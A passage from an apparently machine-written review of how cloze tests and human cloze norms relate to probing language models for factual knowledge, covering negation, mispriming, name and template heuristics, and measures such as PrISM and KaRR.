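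An earlier experiment by Haeuser and Kray found the opposite on both measures. Its participants read for comprehension and did not have to judge each sentence. Brockmeyer-Koch and Schimke suggest that their own participants knew to expect nonsense and could dismiss it quickly, but needed more time to make sense of a surprising but possible sentence. Slow reading is therefore not a direct sign of poor comprehension, even when the experimenter controls predictability.

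Plausibility judgments also depended on the task. During the experiment, students judged only 58% of the unpredictable but plausible sentences to be possible. When 45 other people judged the same sentences without time pressure, they judged 84% to be possible.

### True, false and senseless sentences

A sentence can be implausible because it makes no sense or because it is false. Peter Hagoort and colleagues compared the two in 2004 by having participants read that Dutch trains are "yellow", "white" or "sour". The "yellow" version is true, as Dutch people know. The "white" version makes sense but is false. The "sour" version makes no sense, because sourness is a property of food, not trains.

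The researchers tested whether the brain works out what a sentence means before comparing it with the facts. If so, the response to "sour" should start earlier than the response to "white". They recorded brain responses from 30 people, using 40 sentences of each kind. Both "white" and "sour" produced a larger N400 than "yellow". The two responses started and peaked at about the same time, though the response to "sour" was slightly larger. In brain scans with the same sentences, both words increased activity in the left inferior prefrontal cortex. The team concluded that the brain retrieves word meanings and world knowledge together, within about 400 milliseconds.

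Other measurements did distinguish false sentences from senseless ones. False sentences produced a burst of fast gamma activity (roughly 30 to 70 cycles per second), while senseless ones produced a stronger slow theta rhythm (4 to 7 cycles per second).

The main text of the report gives no cloze probabilities for the three words. A Dutch person completing "The Dutch trains are" seems more likely to write "yellow" than "white", so the N400 to "white" could be a response to a missed expectation rather than to a falsehood. The conclusion about timing still holds, since readers who expect "yellow" must already have retrieved the fact. But the N400 doesn't show that readers checked whether the sentence was true. The differences in brain rhythm between "white" and "sour" are harder to explain by predictability, since few people would supply either word.

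Cloze norms for a sentence about Dutch trains would have been hard to interpret, because cloze probability for a factual sentence depends on what the people in the norming group know. A Dutch group would often write "yellow" because its members know the color of the trains, while people who had never been to the Netherlands might write "fast". If everyone in the group knows the fact, a high cloze probability cannot separate predictability from knowledge.

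### Does filling blanks show understanding across sentences?

A similar argument has gone on in education since about 1970. Teachers had adopted Taylor's test as a quick measure of reading comprehension, but the psychologist John Carroll objected that people could fill in many blanks from the few words around them. According to Špetla and Foltýnek, Carroll thought they could do this even in meaningless text, as long as it kept its grammatical cues. A reader might score well without following the ideas that run through the passage.

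One way to test whether readers use information from earlier sentences to fill in the blanks is to scramble the order of a passage's sentences. If readers do use it, they should fill fewer blanks correctly in the scrambled version. McKamey describes a 1977 study in which Chihara, Oller, Weaver and Chavez-Oller did this with two passages, deleting every sixth word from one and every seventh from the other. Both native English speakers and learners did worse when the sentences were scrambled. Cziko in 1978 and McKenna and Layton in 1990 also found evidence that readers use information from earlier sentences. But Kibby in 1980, and Shanahan, Kamil and Tobin in 1982, found no significant difference between normal and scrambled passages among native speakers.

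Markham's *The Cloze Procedure and Intersentential Comprehension in College-Level German* describes weaknesses in the experiments on both sides. Chihara and colleagues presented their scrambled passages as numbered lists of sentences, with blanks at irregular intervals and sometimes right next to each other, and this layout may have made the passages harder. Shanahan and colleagues lengthened or shortened each sentence to a multiple of five words so that every fifth word would still be missing after scrambling. Henk replied in 1982 that this editing probably disturbed the links between sentences in the normal version too, which would have left less for scrambling to disrupt.

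Markham's own experiment, published in 1988, avoided both problems. The passages were in German, with every eighth word missing. The scrambled versions kept the same deletions and paragraph layout by letting the interval vary between seven and nine words. Students restored an average of 34.0% of the exact words in normal passages and 31.0% in scrambled ones. Markham also moved five sentences from each passage into an unrelated one. For these sentences, the average was 23.9% in the original passage and 21.5% in the unrelated one. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Markham concluded that cloze is mainly a sentence-level task.

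That conclusion is too strong for the data. The comparison of normal and scrambled passages involved 84 students, and the published variances are compatible with a true difference anywhere from slightly below zero to about seven percentage points. But even seven points would be small compared with the effect of language ability, since beginners restored 19.6% of the words and advanced students restored 51.4%.

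In their review, Špetla and Foltýnek count at least 16 studies of this question, and all but three found that cloze scores depend on information beyond the sentence. Their sample includes only papers with "cloze" in the title and at least five citations, so the count supports that finding but doesn't settle the question. The studies also used different kinds of blanks, which may explain much of the disagreement. Deleting words at a fixed interval removes many words like "the" and "of", which a reader can usually restore from grammar alone. Alderson and Bachman therefore proposed choosing the blanks deliberately, so that some require information from other sentences.

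In two studies that McKamey describes, learners thought aloud as they filled in blanks. Sasaki, in 1996, deleted every sixth word and found that eight students could fill most blanks with information from the same clause. Yamashita, in 2003, chose blanks that should need information from other sentences, and twelve participants mentioned that kind of information most often. Brown (2002), in *Do Cloze Tests Work?*, argues that both camps were right about what they found but wrong to exclude the other possibility, since grammar and the wider text both constrain which word a writer uses.

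Even if cloze scores were sensitive to other sentences, they would not measure comprehension alone. McKamey notes that they correlate with almost every kind of language test, including reading (0.80), dictation (0.82) and listening (0.71). Ashby-Davis pointed out that people filling blanks read more slowly than usual and have to produce words, as a writer does. Someone could understand a passage and still fail to guess the author's word.

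### Scoring the answers

The scoring method determines how much that last problem matters. Exact-word scoring accepts only the word the tester deleted. It is quick, and Taylor found it almost as good as more generous scoring for native speakers. Acceptable-answer scoring, also known as semantic scoring, gives credit for any word that fits. When the same answers to Markham's normal passages were scored both ways, the average was 34.0% with exact-word scoring and 62.5% with acceptable-answer scoring, so exact-word scoring had counted nearly half of the answers that made sense as wrong.

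The list of answers for acceptable-answer scoring is hard to complete in advance. Brown had three teachers, all native speakers of English, write a list before scoring, but they found more good answers while scoring and had to recheck the earlier tests against the longer list. Špetla and Foltýnek describe a study by O'Toole and King in which the most able students benefited most from this scoring, perhaps because they had more words to choose from.

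A more elaborate method, clozentropy, gives a test-taker's answer more credit when more native speakers gave the same answer, using a logarithmic scale. This suits a test of how closely learners follow the conventions of a language, but it would work poorly for factual questions because it would reward popular mistakes.

In multiple-choice scoring, test-takers choose between the right word and a few distractors. This removes the problem of synonyms, but test-takers only have to recognise the word rather than think of it. Someone also has to write distractors that are wrong but tempting. One shortcut is to use a random word from the surrounding text as the only distractor.

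Cloze tests can be made and scored in many ways, and their results vary widely. Brown found that the reliabilities reported in earlier research ran from 0.13 to 0.96. Reliability measures how consistently a test ranks the people who take it, and a value of 1 means random error doesn't affect the scores. Validity, here the correlation with another test of the same ability, ran from 0.06 to 0.91. *Three Strategies for “Tailoring” Cloze Tests in Secondary EFL* reports a similar spread for 50 tests that Brown made from randomly chosen library passages and gave to 2,298 students in Japan. The tests' reliabilities ran from 0.17 to 1.00 and their validities from 0.00 to 0.71.

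Even a single test can land at either end of the range. Brown had given the same 50-blank test to several groups of students. In the group with the widest range of ability, the standard deviation of the scores was 12.45 and the reliability was 0.95. In the group with the narrowest, the standard deviation was 3.38 and the reliability only 0.31. A standard formula shows how much random error there is in a typical score:

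typical error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

The result is about 2.8 points for both groups. The test was just as precise in the second group, but its students were so similar that an error of 2.8 points jumbled their ranking. Reliability therefore depends on both the test and the people who take it, and the same would apply to a factual benchmark and the models it ranks.

### From groups of people to a single model

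Experimenters who use cloze norming measure predictability with one group of people and get evidence of comprehension from another group's brain responses, reading times or judgments. In a test like LAMA, the probability of "Florence" after "Dante was born in" is both the measure of predictability and the evidence of knowledge. To separate the two as these experimenters do, a tester needs another measure of predictability, such as the probability of "Florence" when the prompt doesn't mention Dante.

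Cloze probabilities and next-token probabilities also mean different things, even when they are equal. A cloze probability pools single answers from many people, while a model produces a whole distribution for one prompt. Suppose 100 people complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in the town of", and 40 write "Vimmerby" and 60 write "Stockholm". The cloze probability of "Vimmerby" is 0.40, but all 100 people could have been certain of their answers, or all could have been unsure. If a model gives "Vimmerby" a probability of 0.40, a single system is dividing its probability between answers, so the number can't be the share of respondents who know the fact.

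The instructions given to the norming group also affect cloze probabilities. Quante and colleagues asked for the first noun that came to mind, while Brockmeyer-Koch and Schimke asked for the most suitable word. If 100 people all favour the same word over another by 60 to 40, and each writes whatever comes to mind first, the cloze probabilities should be near 0.60 and 0.40, much as when a program samples from a model. If each instead writes the word they consider best, they all write the same one and its cloze probability is 1, as with greedy decoding. A cloze probability can therefore fail to show preferences that would appear in a model's distribution.

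A model's probabilities can also be measured below the smallest nonzero value in a cloze norm, which is one respondent's share of the answers. A tester who reads the probabilities directly can see whether a model gives "pines" 0.001 and "tulips" 0.00001, but one who estimates them from 50 sampled answers cannot get any value between 0 and 0.02. Checking such small probabilities against human expectations would take a very large norming study. An experimenter would need about 3,000 respondents to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a word that one person in a thousand would give.

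## Do model predictions follow what people expect or what is true?

The word people expect at the end of a sentence usually makes the sentence true, so a model that has only learned what people tend to write can look much like one that has stored the facts. Cloze norms show how closely a model's predictions follow people's expectations. Researchers test whether the predictions also follow the truth by using sentences that the expected word makes false, such as "A robin is not a bird".

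### Comparing models with cloze norms

*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) uses published norms that record how people completed 3,085 English sentence stems, with at least 100 responses per stem. The same stems were given to Pythia models, which differ in size but learned from the same collection of text. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people's top answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". The largest model tested has 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Its top five tokens were "swarm", "bee", "h", "was" and "colony", where "h" and "was" may be the beginnings of "hive" and "wasp".

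The model's probabilities had a correlation of 0.49 with the cloze probabilities. They agreed fairly well on words that almost everyone or almost nobody gave, but the model gave too little probability to words in between. Words with a cloze probability of 0.75 received only about 0.25 from the model. Jacobs and Grobol looked up only the first token of each answer, but this can't explain the shortfall, because a first token is always at least as probable as the whole word. The shortfall also remained when they rescaled the model's probabilities to cover only the answers that people had given.

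One explanation they offer is that people may not choose words in proportion to how strongly each comes to mind. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 0.25 and 15 others 0.05 each. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them, which raises the leading word to 0.625. People with the same underlying expectations as the model could therefore give the leading word a much higher cloze probability if they favoured it in the same way.

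Changing the temperature never changes which word ranks first, so it can't explain differences in order. In *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (2024), an earlier comparison with the same norms, Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang found that a 160-million-parameter Pythia model ranked people's most common answer first only 28% of the time.

Larger Pythia models matched people's answers better and depended less on stock phrases. Jacobs and Grobol scored each word by how often it follows the preceding four words in Wikipedia, and compared these scores with the models' rankings. The correlation fell from 0.57 for the model with 70 million parameters to 0.44 for the one with 2.8 billion. This suggests that a high probability from a larger model is less likely to come from a familiar run of words, though it could still come from looser associations. Jacobs and Grobol caution that their results may not apply to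 other kinds of model, including those trained with reinforcement learning.

### Predicting reading effort

Psychologists increasingly use model probabilities instead of cloze norms to predict how much effort a word takes to read. They usually convert the probability into surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | context)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. In *Clozing the Gap*, Nair and Oh (2026) compared how well surprisal from GPT-2 small and surprisal from cloze norms predicted six measures of reading time. GPT-2 surprisal was the better predictor of all four eye-tracking measures. There was no significant difference on the other two, which came from experiments in which people revealed a sentence one word at a time.

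To find out why GPT-2 predicted reading times better than cloze norms did, researchers removed three of its advantages, one at a time. They estimated its probabilities from only as many sampled words as there were human answers. They gave words with similar meanings, such as "couch" and "sofa", the same pooled probability. And they stopped it from distinguishing between rare words. Each change made the predictions of reading time significantly worse. With the small samples, GPT-2 no longer did better than the cloze norms. Much of its advantage therefore comes from the coarse scale of cloze probabilities, not from a better grasp of the sentences.

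Model probabilities also predict brain responses well. Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2021), in *So Cloze yet so Far*, analysed recordings from 334 people and found that surprisal from GPT-3 and two other models matched the N400 more closely than cloze probability did. Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Prediction*, used sentences such as "On his vacation, he got some much needed", which ended in "rest", "relaxation", "sun" or "airlines". GPT-3's surprisal explained the N400 better than cloze probabilities or plausibility ratings did. They conclude that apparent effects of plausibility can be reduced to differences in predictability.

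If so, the different brain responses to "wheelchair" and "bird" in the experiment by Quante and colleagues may reflect differences in predictability too small for their norms to detect. But GPT-3's probabilities can't show whether this is true, because they partly reflect plausibility too. People seldom write about implausible events, so a model trained on their writing will give implausible words low probabilities.

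None of this shows that a model understands a text or knows whether it is true. Jacobs and Grobol point out that larger models tend to predict reading times worse than smaller ones, even though they can memorise more of their training text. If a close match to reading times were a sign of knowledge, we would expect larger models to predict them better.

Models can also arrive at similar predictions in different ways. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, compared GPT-2, a Pythia model of similar size and RoBERTa, which fills gaps as BERT does. These models process text in layers, and the logit lens converts each layer's activations into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. GPT-2's and Pythia's final probabilities had a correlation of 0.92. But Pythia's probabilities for people's answers rose gradually from layer to layer, while GPT-2's changed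 sharply at the end. In the early layers, Pythia's top guesses were mostly strings of brackets and other symbols, while GPT-2's were mostly ordinary words.

Buxó-Lugo and colleagues also describe an error in Natural Stories, a popular collection of reading times. The original release misaligned the times with the text by one word. Researchers had still reported that surprisal predicted these times well, so a good statistical fit evidently did not guarantee that surprisal measured the effort of reading each word.

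### When the expected word is false

Even a perfect match to the N400 would not show that a model distinguishes true sentences from false ones, because the N400 often doesn't differ between them. In 1983, Fischler and colleagues recorded brain responses to simple statements about categories. According to *Strong Prediction*, by Michaelov and colleagues, "bird" produced a similarly small N400 in "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is not a bird", while "vehicle" produced a larger one in both. The response depended on whether the two nouns were related, not on whether the statement was true. A more recent experiment did find a small effect of meaning, with "crops" producing a smaller N400 in "farmers often grow crops" than in "farmers rarely grow crops".

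*What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) adapted Fischler's items to test whether BERT gives a sentence's true ending a higher probability than a false one. Each of 18 nouns appeared in an affirmative and a negated sentence with the same two endings. For example, the test compared "bird" with "tree" after "A robin is a" and again after "A robin is not a". BERT gave the higher probability to the true ending in every affirmative sentence and to the false ending in every negated one.

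The test sets truth against what people write, since hardly anyone would have a reason to write a true sentence like "A robin is not a tree". Ettinger also tried a few sentences that people might actually say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy". The larger BERT model preferred the true ending in all of the natural negated sentences, but in none of the less natural ones, such as those about whether vitamins are "not very good" or "not very bad". Ettinger thinks the natural statements were probably more common in the training data.

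*Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) tested negation on a larger scale by adding "not" or a similar word to the prompts in LAMA. BERT ranked "fly" first after both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot", and gave it a higher probability after "cannot". For relations in which many subjects share one object, the larger BERT model gave the same top answer to the original and negated prompts 45% of the time, and its two rankings of all the candidates had a correlation of 0.85.

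Some of the changes caused by adding "not" were sensible. After "The capital of X is not", the models' top predictions included "known" and "mentioned", which are more natural continuations than a city other than the capital. Scoring the models on whether they name such a city would miss this.

Kassner and Schütze suspected that BERT's training text contained too few negated sentences, so they trained a new copy on an artificial text with equal numbers of positive and negative statements. It learned the statements in that text but could not infer that someone described as "good" is "not bad" unless the text included that statement. After further training to label sentences as true or false, it labelled every unseen sentence correctly. So BERT could learn how "not" affects truth, but it had not learned this from predicting missing words.

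For a time, larger models seemed to do worse. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) tested models of several sizes on negated facts and found that the smallest GPT-Neo model (125 million parameters) was the least likely to supply the false word. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) describes a similar trend for sentences beginning with "few", such as "Few robins are birds".

### Negation in recent models

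Recent models respond to negation, but often not strongly enough to change the answer. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six openly available models, including Llama 3.1 and Mistral, on 648 pairs of prompts that differed only in a negation, such as "An animal that can fly is a" and "An animal that cannot fly is a". Each pair had two candidate answers, one right for each prompt. The models preferred the right answer for 92% to 97% of the positive prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, where guessing would score 50%.

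Zhou and colleagues also measured sensitivity, the share of pairs in which negation shifts the ratio between the two answers in the right direction. It was between 95% and 98%. A model can be sensitive and still wrong. For example, if "bird" is 40 times as probable as "fish" after "can fly" and twice as probable after "cannot fly", negation has cut the ratio by a factor of 20, but "bird" is still the more probable answer. When the researchers stopped the later layers from drawing on most of the prompt, Llama's accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8%, so some of its errors came from later processing overriding a better answer.

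In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on eight models. Two were commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, though neither is its developer's most capable. They added a negation to questions such as "What is the capital of India?" and checked whether models that had answered the original correctly gave the same answer again. Across all their tests, the models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. The table shows how often some of them did so on two sets of factual prompts.

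| Model | Questions (PopQA) | Unfinished sentences (RippleEdits) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7% | 86.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.2% | 85.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.8% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.7% | 56.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.7% | 49.0% |

Within the Gemma family, the larger model did better, unlike the models in the 2023 studies. These percentages probably overstate how badly the models understand "not". Yoon and colleagues checked that the negated questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but not whether anyone would ask them. A model trained to be helpful may answer "What is not the capital of India?" as if "not" were a typing error. Even so, the models could often make sense of such questions. When they changed their answer, 87% to 98% of the new answers were of the right kind, such as another city.

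Models were more likely to repeat an answer when they had been more confident in it. This fits a suggestion in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024) that a model may predict "bird" after "A robin is not a" because its stored knowledge about robins outweighs the effect of "not". If so, failing on a negated prompt doesn't show that the model lacks the fact, and may even indicate that it has stored the fact firmly.

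A training experiment supports this separation by making a model much better at handling "not" without noticeably improving its recall of facts. Yoon and colleagues trained the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to shift its probabilities further when a question contains a negation, with larger shifts for answers it was more confident in. On PopQA, the share of negated questions for which it changed its answer rose from 58.1% to 96.6%, while its accuracy on the original questions went from 21.9% to 22.1%.

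### Misleading words before the prompt

Kassner and Schütze's other test, mispriming, puts a misleading word before an unchanged sentence, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". They used only prompts that the larger BERT model had answered correctly, so any error must come from the added text. For relations in which many subjects share one object, the model answered wrongly 22% of the time after a random word, such as "Dinosaurs?" before "Munich is located in". The error rate was 48% after a correct answer to another prompt of the same type, such as "Somalia?", and 60% after a wrong answer that the model had already ranked highly, such as "Prussia?". In the last case, the rate was still 41% when 20 neutral sentences separated the word from the prompt.

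Kassner and Schütze took this as a sign that BERT mainly matches the prompt to similar text and may not have learned facts at all, but the evidence doesn't go that far. After "Cicero? Platonism is named after", BERT ranked "Cicero" first but "Plato" second, ahead of thousands of other words. The misleading word outweighed what the model had learned about Platonism without erasing it. Writers also tend to repeat words they have just used, so a model that predicts text well should raise the probability of recent words.

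This effect persists in newer models. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) calls it contextual entrainment and shows that Llama 3.1 8B gives more probability to words that have already appeared in the prompt. Putting "Japan is in Asia" before "Greece is located in" can raise the probability of "Asia", and even a random word such as "Promotion" becomes more probable after appearing once. The model may still answer correctly when "Asia" becomes more probable, so these results are not directly comparable with BERT's error rates.

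Irrelevant context can even help. Llama's top completions of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football", but they shifted to "Spanish" and related words when irrelevant text came first, perhaps because that text made a factual statement more likely than a poetic one.

*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) provides a way to measure such shifts. For an answer *r* of *n* tokens, a question *q* and some added context *c*:

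D = (1/n) × [log P(r | c, q) − log P(r | q)]

If a misleading sentence lowers the probability of a one-token correct answer from 0.60 to 0.30, D is −0.69 using natural logarithms. A positive value means the context made the answer more probable, as it did for "Spanish". Unlike an error rate, D also measures the effect of a misleading word that makes the correct answer less probable but leaves it as the top prediction.

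## When is a correct completion only a guess?

A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have stored where Lindgren was born, or it may have learned only that people with Swedish-sounding names tend to come from Sweden. A model can also be right because the sentence template makes a common answer likely for any subject, or because the answer is part of the subject's name. LAMA counts the completion as correct in all of these cases.

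### Names that give the answer away

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) uses a quiz to show how a correct answer can be guessed from a person's name. A contestant correctly says that the native language of the actor Jean Marais is French, but could have guessed this because Jean is a typical French name. Asked about Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, the contestant says Italian. BERT gave the same two answers. It also answered "Albanian" for Orane Demazis and "English" for Annick Alane, who both spoke French.

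To find out how much such guesses contributed to BERT's score, the researchers deleted questions with helpful names in two steps. They first removed every question whose answer is part of the subject's name, as "Apple" is part of "Apple Watch". This removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. They then tested whether people's names gave away the answer. For Jean Marais, they asked BERT to complete "Jean is a common name in the following language:" and the same sentence with "Marais". If "French" was among the top three answers to either, they deleted the question. This removed 58% of the questions about native languages and 56% of those about nationality. They called the remaining set LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names".

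The smaller BERT model's score fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first step and to 20.2% after the second. Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT in which a vector learned from Wikipedia replaced the subject's name. Its score fell only from 29.1% on the full set to 28.2% on the reduced one, so the deleted questions were much easier only for the model that was given the names. This counts against the possibility that they were easier just because their subjects were better known.

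### Templates that favour an answer

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) raised a similar objection about templates in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*. In LAMA, the five most common answers for a relation cover 48% of its questions on average. The researchers built a second set, WIKI-UNI, with the same 41 relations, but made every answer to a relation equally frequent, so the top five cover only 7.8%. The larger BERT model's five most frequent predictions for a relation made up 58% of its answers on LAMA and still made up 52% on WIKI-UNI, while its score fell from 30.4% to 16.5%.

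Cao and colleagues hid the subject from BERT, as in "[MASK] was born in ___", and compared the probabilities it gave each answer with the distribution of its predictions for real subjects. The correlation was above 0.6 in more than half of the relations. They call this "guided guessing" because the template makes certain answers likely and the subject has only a moderate influence on the choice. The best-scoring template may even express a different relation from the one being tested. For the places where people worked, "x used to work in y" scored 11.0%, while "x was born in y" scored 40.3%.

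BERT's lower score on WIKI-UNI may partly reflect missing knowledge, because a set that uses every answer equally often has more questions about rarely mentioned places, and BERT may have stored fewer facts about those. In *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024) measured more directly how often the template alone leads to the correct answer. For each handwritten template, they always gave the answer that the smaller BERT model preferred with the subject hidden. This scored 5.2% on LAMA, compared with 37.1% when BERT was given the subject and chose among answers of the right type. (For prompts tuned on other facts, the template alone scored up to 16.5%.) The answer preferred with the subject hidden therefore accounts for few of BERT's successes, although the template may still help BERT choose between several answers that fit the subject.

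A template can also keep a model from giving a fact it has stored. With the subject hidden, BERT gives "Christian" a probability of about 0.9 in the template for religious affiliation. It also answers "Christian" for Albanians, for whom the answer in LAMA is "Muslim", but it answers "Muslim" once Xu and colleagues subtract the template's influence.

### Sorting completions with PrISM

*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) brings these objections together in PrISM, a method for collecting clear examples of four kinds of completion. In generic language modelling, the model continues a text without completing a fact. In guesswork, it gives an answer of the right type but without confidence. In heuristic recall, it answers confidently from a superficial cue. In exact fact recall, it has stored the particular fact and retrieves it.

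PrISM applies three criteria: whether the model is completing a fact at all, whether it is confident, and whether it could be relying on a heuristic. To measure confidence, the researchers put each subject into at least five differently worded templates. Three filters detect heuristics. The first checks for overlap between the answer and the subject's name, the second prompts the model for the country or city where the name is common, and the third replaces the subject with a word such as "She" or "It". The last two filters flag an answer if it is among the model's top ten predictions for the altered prompt. Wikipedia page views give a rough indication of whether the model is likely to have stored facts about a subject.

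| Kind of completion | Subject | Further requirements | Example from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | Topic of a Wikipedia article | The article's next word is not a name or number | "Nara also enjoyed success in the *singles*" |
| Guesswork | Real, under 1,000 page views | Right type of answer, in the top three for only one wording | "Joseph Clay was originally from *Ohio*" |
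| Heuristic recall | Invented | In the top three for at least five wordings, flagged by one filter | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of *Ukraine*" |
| Exact fact recall | Real, over 1,000 page views | Correct, in the top three for at least five wordings, no flag | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of *Singapore*" |

A correct answer can still count as a guess under these rules. Many completions, such as an answer that ranks in the top three for three wordings, belong to none of the four groups because PrISM is designed to collect clean examples rather than classify every completion. Across seven relations, only 191 facts met the strict requirements for exact recall for GPT-2 XL, and about 600 did for each of two Llama 2 models.

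Saynova and colleagues also examined 1,209 prompts from CounterFact, a dataset that earlier researchers had used to study where models store facts. GPT-2 XL completes all of them correctly, but the filters flagged 510 that it may have completed using heuristics, including "MacApp, a product created by", which the model completes with "Apple". Only 478 prompts had both a popular subject and no flag.

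Invented subjects can be used to test the filters, since a model can't have stored facts about them. GPT-2 XL made 1,771 confident predictions about invented subjects that no filter flagged. For example, it linked "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, perhaps because of the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer. The filters therefore miss some heuristics, and a few of the examples classed as exact recall may rely on them.

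### Differences inside the model

Each layer of these models has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Causal tracing shows which parts matter for a prediction. The researcher adds noise to the model's representation of the subject, which usually makes the prediction less probable, then restores one internal state at a time and measures how much of the lost probability returns. Earlier work had used this method to argue that models retrieve facts in the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, at the last token of the subject.

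In PrISM's examples, only exact recall clearly showed this pattern. For generic language modelling and guesswork, the late layers at the last token of the prompt mattered most, and for heuristic recall no position stood out. But when the researchers mixed the three fact-related kinds in nearly equal numbers, the average looked like exact recall, even though two-thirds of the examples were of the other two kinds. Averaging over correct answers can therefore make a model appear to retrieve facts when it is guessing.

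The team also blocked the last token from reading the subject. In GPT-2 XL, this lowered the prediction's probability by up to 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic language modelling. Heuristic recall showed no comparable drop. That makes sense for predictions that come from the template, and these even became more probable. But guesses based on a name should depend on the name, and their probability fell only slightly. The researchers say that explaining this needs further analysis.

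A small neural network trained on the causal tracing results identified the kind of completion with 72% to 78% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. This may overstate how well heuristics can be detected from a model's internal states. All the examples of heuristic recall have invented subjects and all the examples of exact recall have popular ones, so the network may partly have learned to tell unfamiliar subjects from familiar ones. The tracing patterns also changed when the researchers selected low-probability predictions, so some of the differences may reflect the probability the model assigned to the answer.

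### Counting only what the subject adds

To apply the idea of cloze norming to facts, a tester can run the prompt with its subject removed or replaced, and count only the probability that the subject adds. For a subject *s*, relation *r* and object *o*:

gain = log₂ P(o | s, r) − log₂ P(o | r)

Here P(o | r), the baseline, is the object's probability without the subject. It keeps the rest of the sentence, unlike a correction for how common an answer is in general. A gain of one bit means that naming the subject doubles the answer's probability.

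The following table applies the formula to Lindgren, using invented probabilities. The prompt ends in "was born in the country of" for "Sweden" and in "was born in the town of" for the other two answers.

| Answer | With "Astrid Lindgren" | With "She" | With a made-up Swedish name | Gain over "She" | Gain over the made-up name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 5.3 bits | 0.4 bits |
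| Vimmerby | 0.30 | 0.0001 | 0.003 | 11.6 bits | 6.6 bits |
| Stockholm | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 4.6 bits | −0.7 bits |

Compared with "She", Lindgren's name makes "Sweden" 40 times as probable, a gain of 5.3 bits. But the wrong answer, "Stockholm", gains nearly as much, because any Swedish name makes Swedish towns more likely. Using the made-up name as the baseline removes this effect. "Stockholm" now has a negative gain, while "Vimmerby" still gains 6.6 bits, which is good evidence that the model has stored something about Lindgren in particular. The made-up name already gives "Sweden" a probability of 0.60, so even complete certainty would add only 0.7 bits, and the small gain for "Sweden" doesn't show that the model lacks the fact.

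A tester could subtract one probability from the other instead of dividing. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, divide, and write that the choice affects only where to set the threshold for counting a fact as known. In the example, however, the two methods rank the answers differently. Compared with "She", "Sweden" gains more probability than "Vimmerby" (0.78 against 0.30) but fewer bits. Ratios are better at revealing knowledge of rare answers, but they can exaggerate it. An answer that goes from one in a million to one in ten thousand also gains 6.6 bits, although the model would almost never give it.

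Replacing the subject with another word can change the kind of answer the model predicts. GPT-2 XL confidently gave "London" as the place where the invented "Oasis of Prejudice" was founded. PrISM's filter could not show whether the template led to this answer, because the same templates mostly produced years when the subject was a word such as "It". A baseline computed from a prompt with "It" would give "London" too low a probability and overstate the gain from naming the subject.

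Removing the subject also fails to expose a model that links the subject and object but ignores the relation. It might favour "Stockholm" for Lindgren because texts about Lindgren often mention the city, whatever the sentence asks. Dong and colleagues therefore add a comparison with prompts that name the subject but leave the relation open:

KaRR = √[ P(o | s, r) / P(o | r) × P(o | s, r) / P(o | s) ]

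The test of this measure on GPT-2 XL used true facts and false ones, which were made by replacing the true object with a wrong one that the template favours. The shares of true facts given below are calculated from the published error rates.

| Method for counting a fact as known | True facts counted | False facts counted |
|---|---|---|
| Object ranked first | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Object in the top ten | 17.0% | 64.3% |
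| High average probability over several prompts | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| High KaRR | 16.9% | 1.9% |

KaRR separates true from false facts best, but the test suits it because dividing by P(o | r) corrects for the same preference that the false facts rely on. The test doesn't include false facts that could be guessed from a name, such as Ceccaldi speaking Italian.

### Is an inference from a name knowledge?

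Subtracting the effect of a name removes information that is often correct. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (Inoshita, 2026) found that large language models predict nationality from names alone better than models trained specifically for the task, and that when they are wrong, they still tend to choose the right region. A model that links names ending in "-ovich" with Slavic languages has learned a true association, which is useful for guessing a stranger's nationality.

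Such an inference is not knowledge of the particular person, though, and it fails for people like Ceccaldi whose names are misleading. A tester should subtract its contribution from the score when measuring whether the model has stored the triple (Lindgren, born-in, Sweden), but not when measuring how often the model's answers are right.

Names may matter less when a prompt contains other clues. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) tested prompts that identify the subject indirectly through context and found no systematic evidence that real names bias the answers, though it used only a limited set of common names. In *NameBERT* (2026), GPT-4o correctly answered 33.6% of 1,041 questions whose answer is a person's name, and its wrong names had a similar mix of nationalities to the right ones. This suggests that the model did not simply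 default to English names, but it doesn't show that each wrong name had the right nationality.

### Filtering or subtracting

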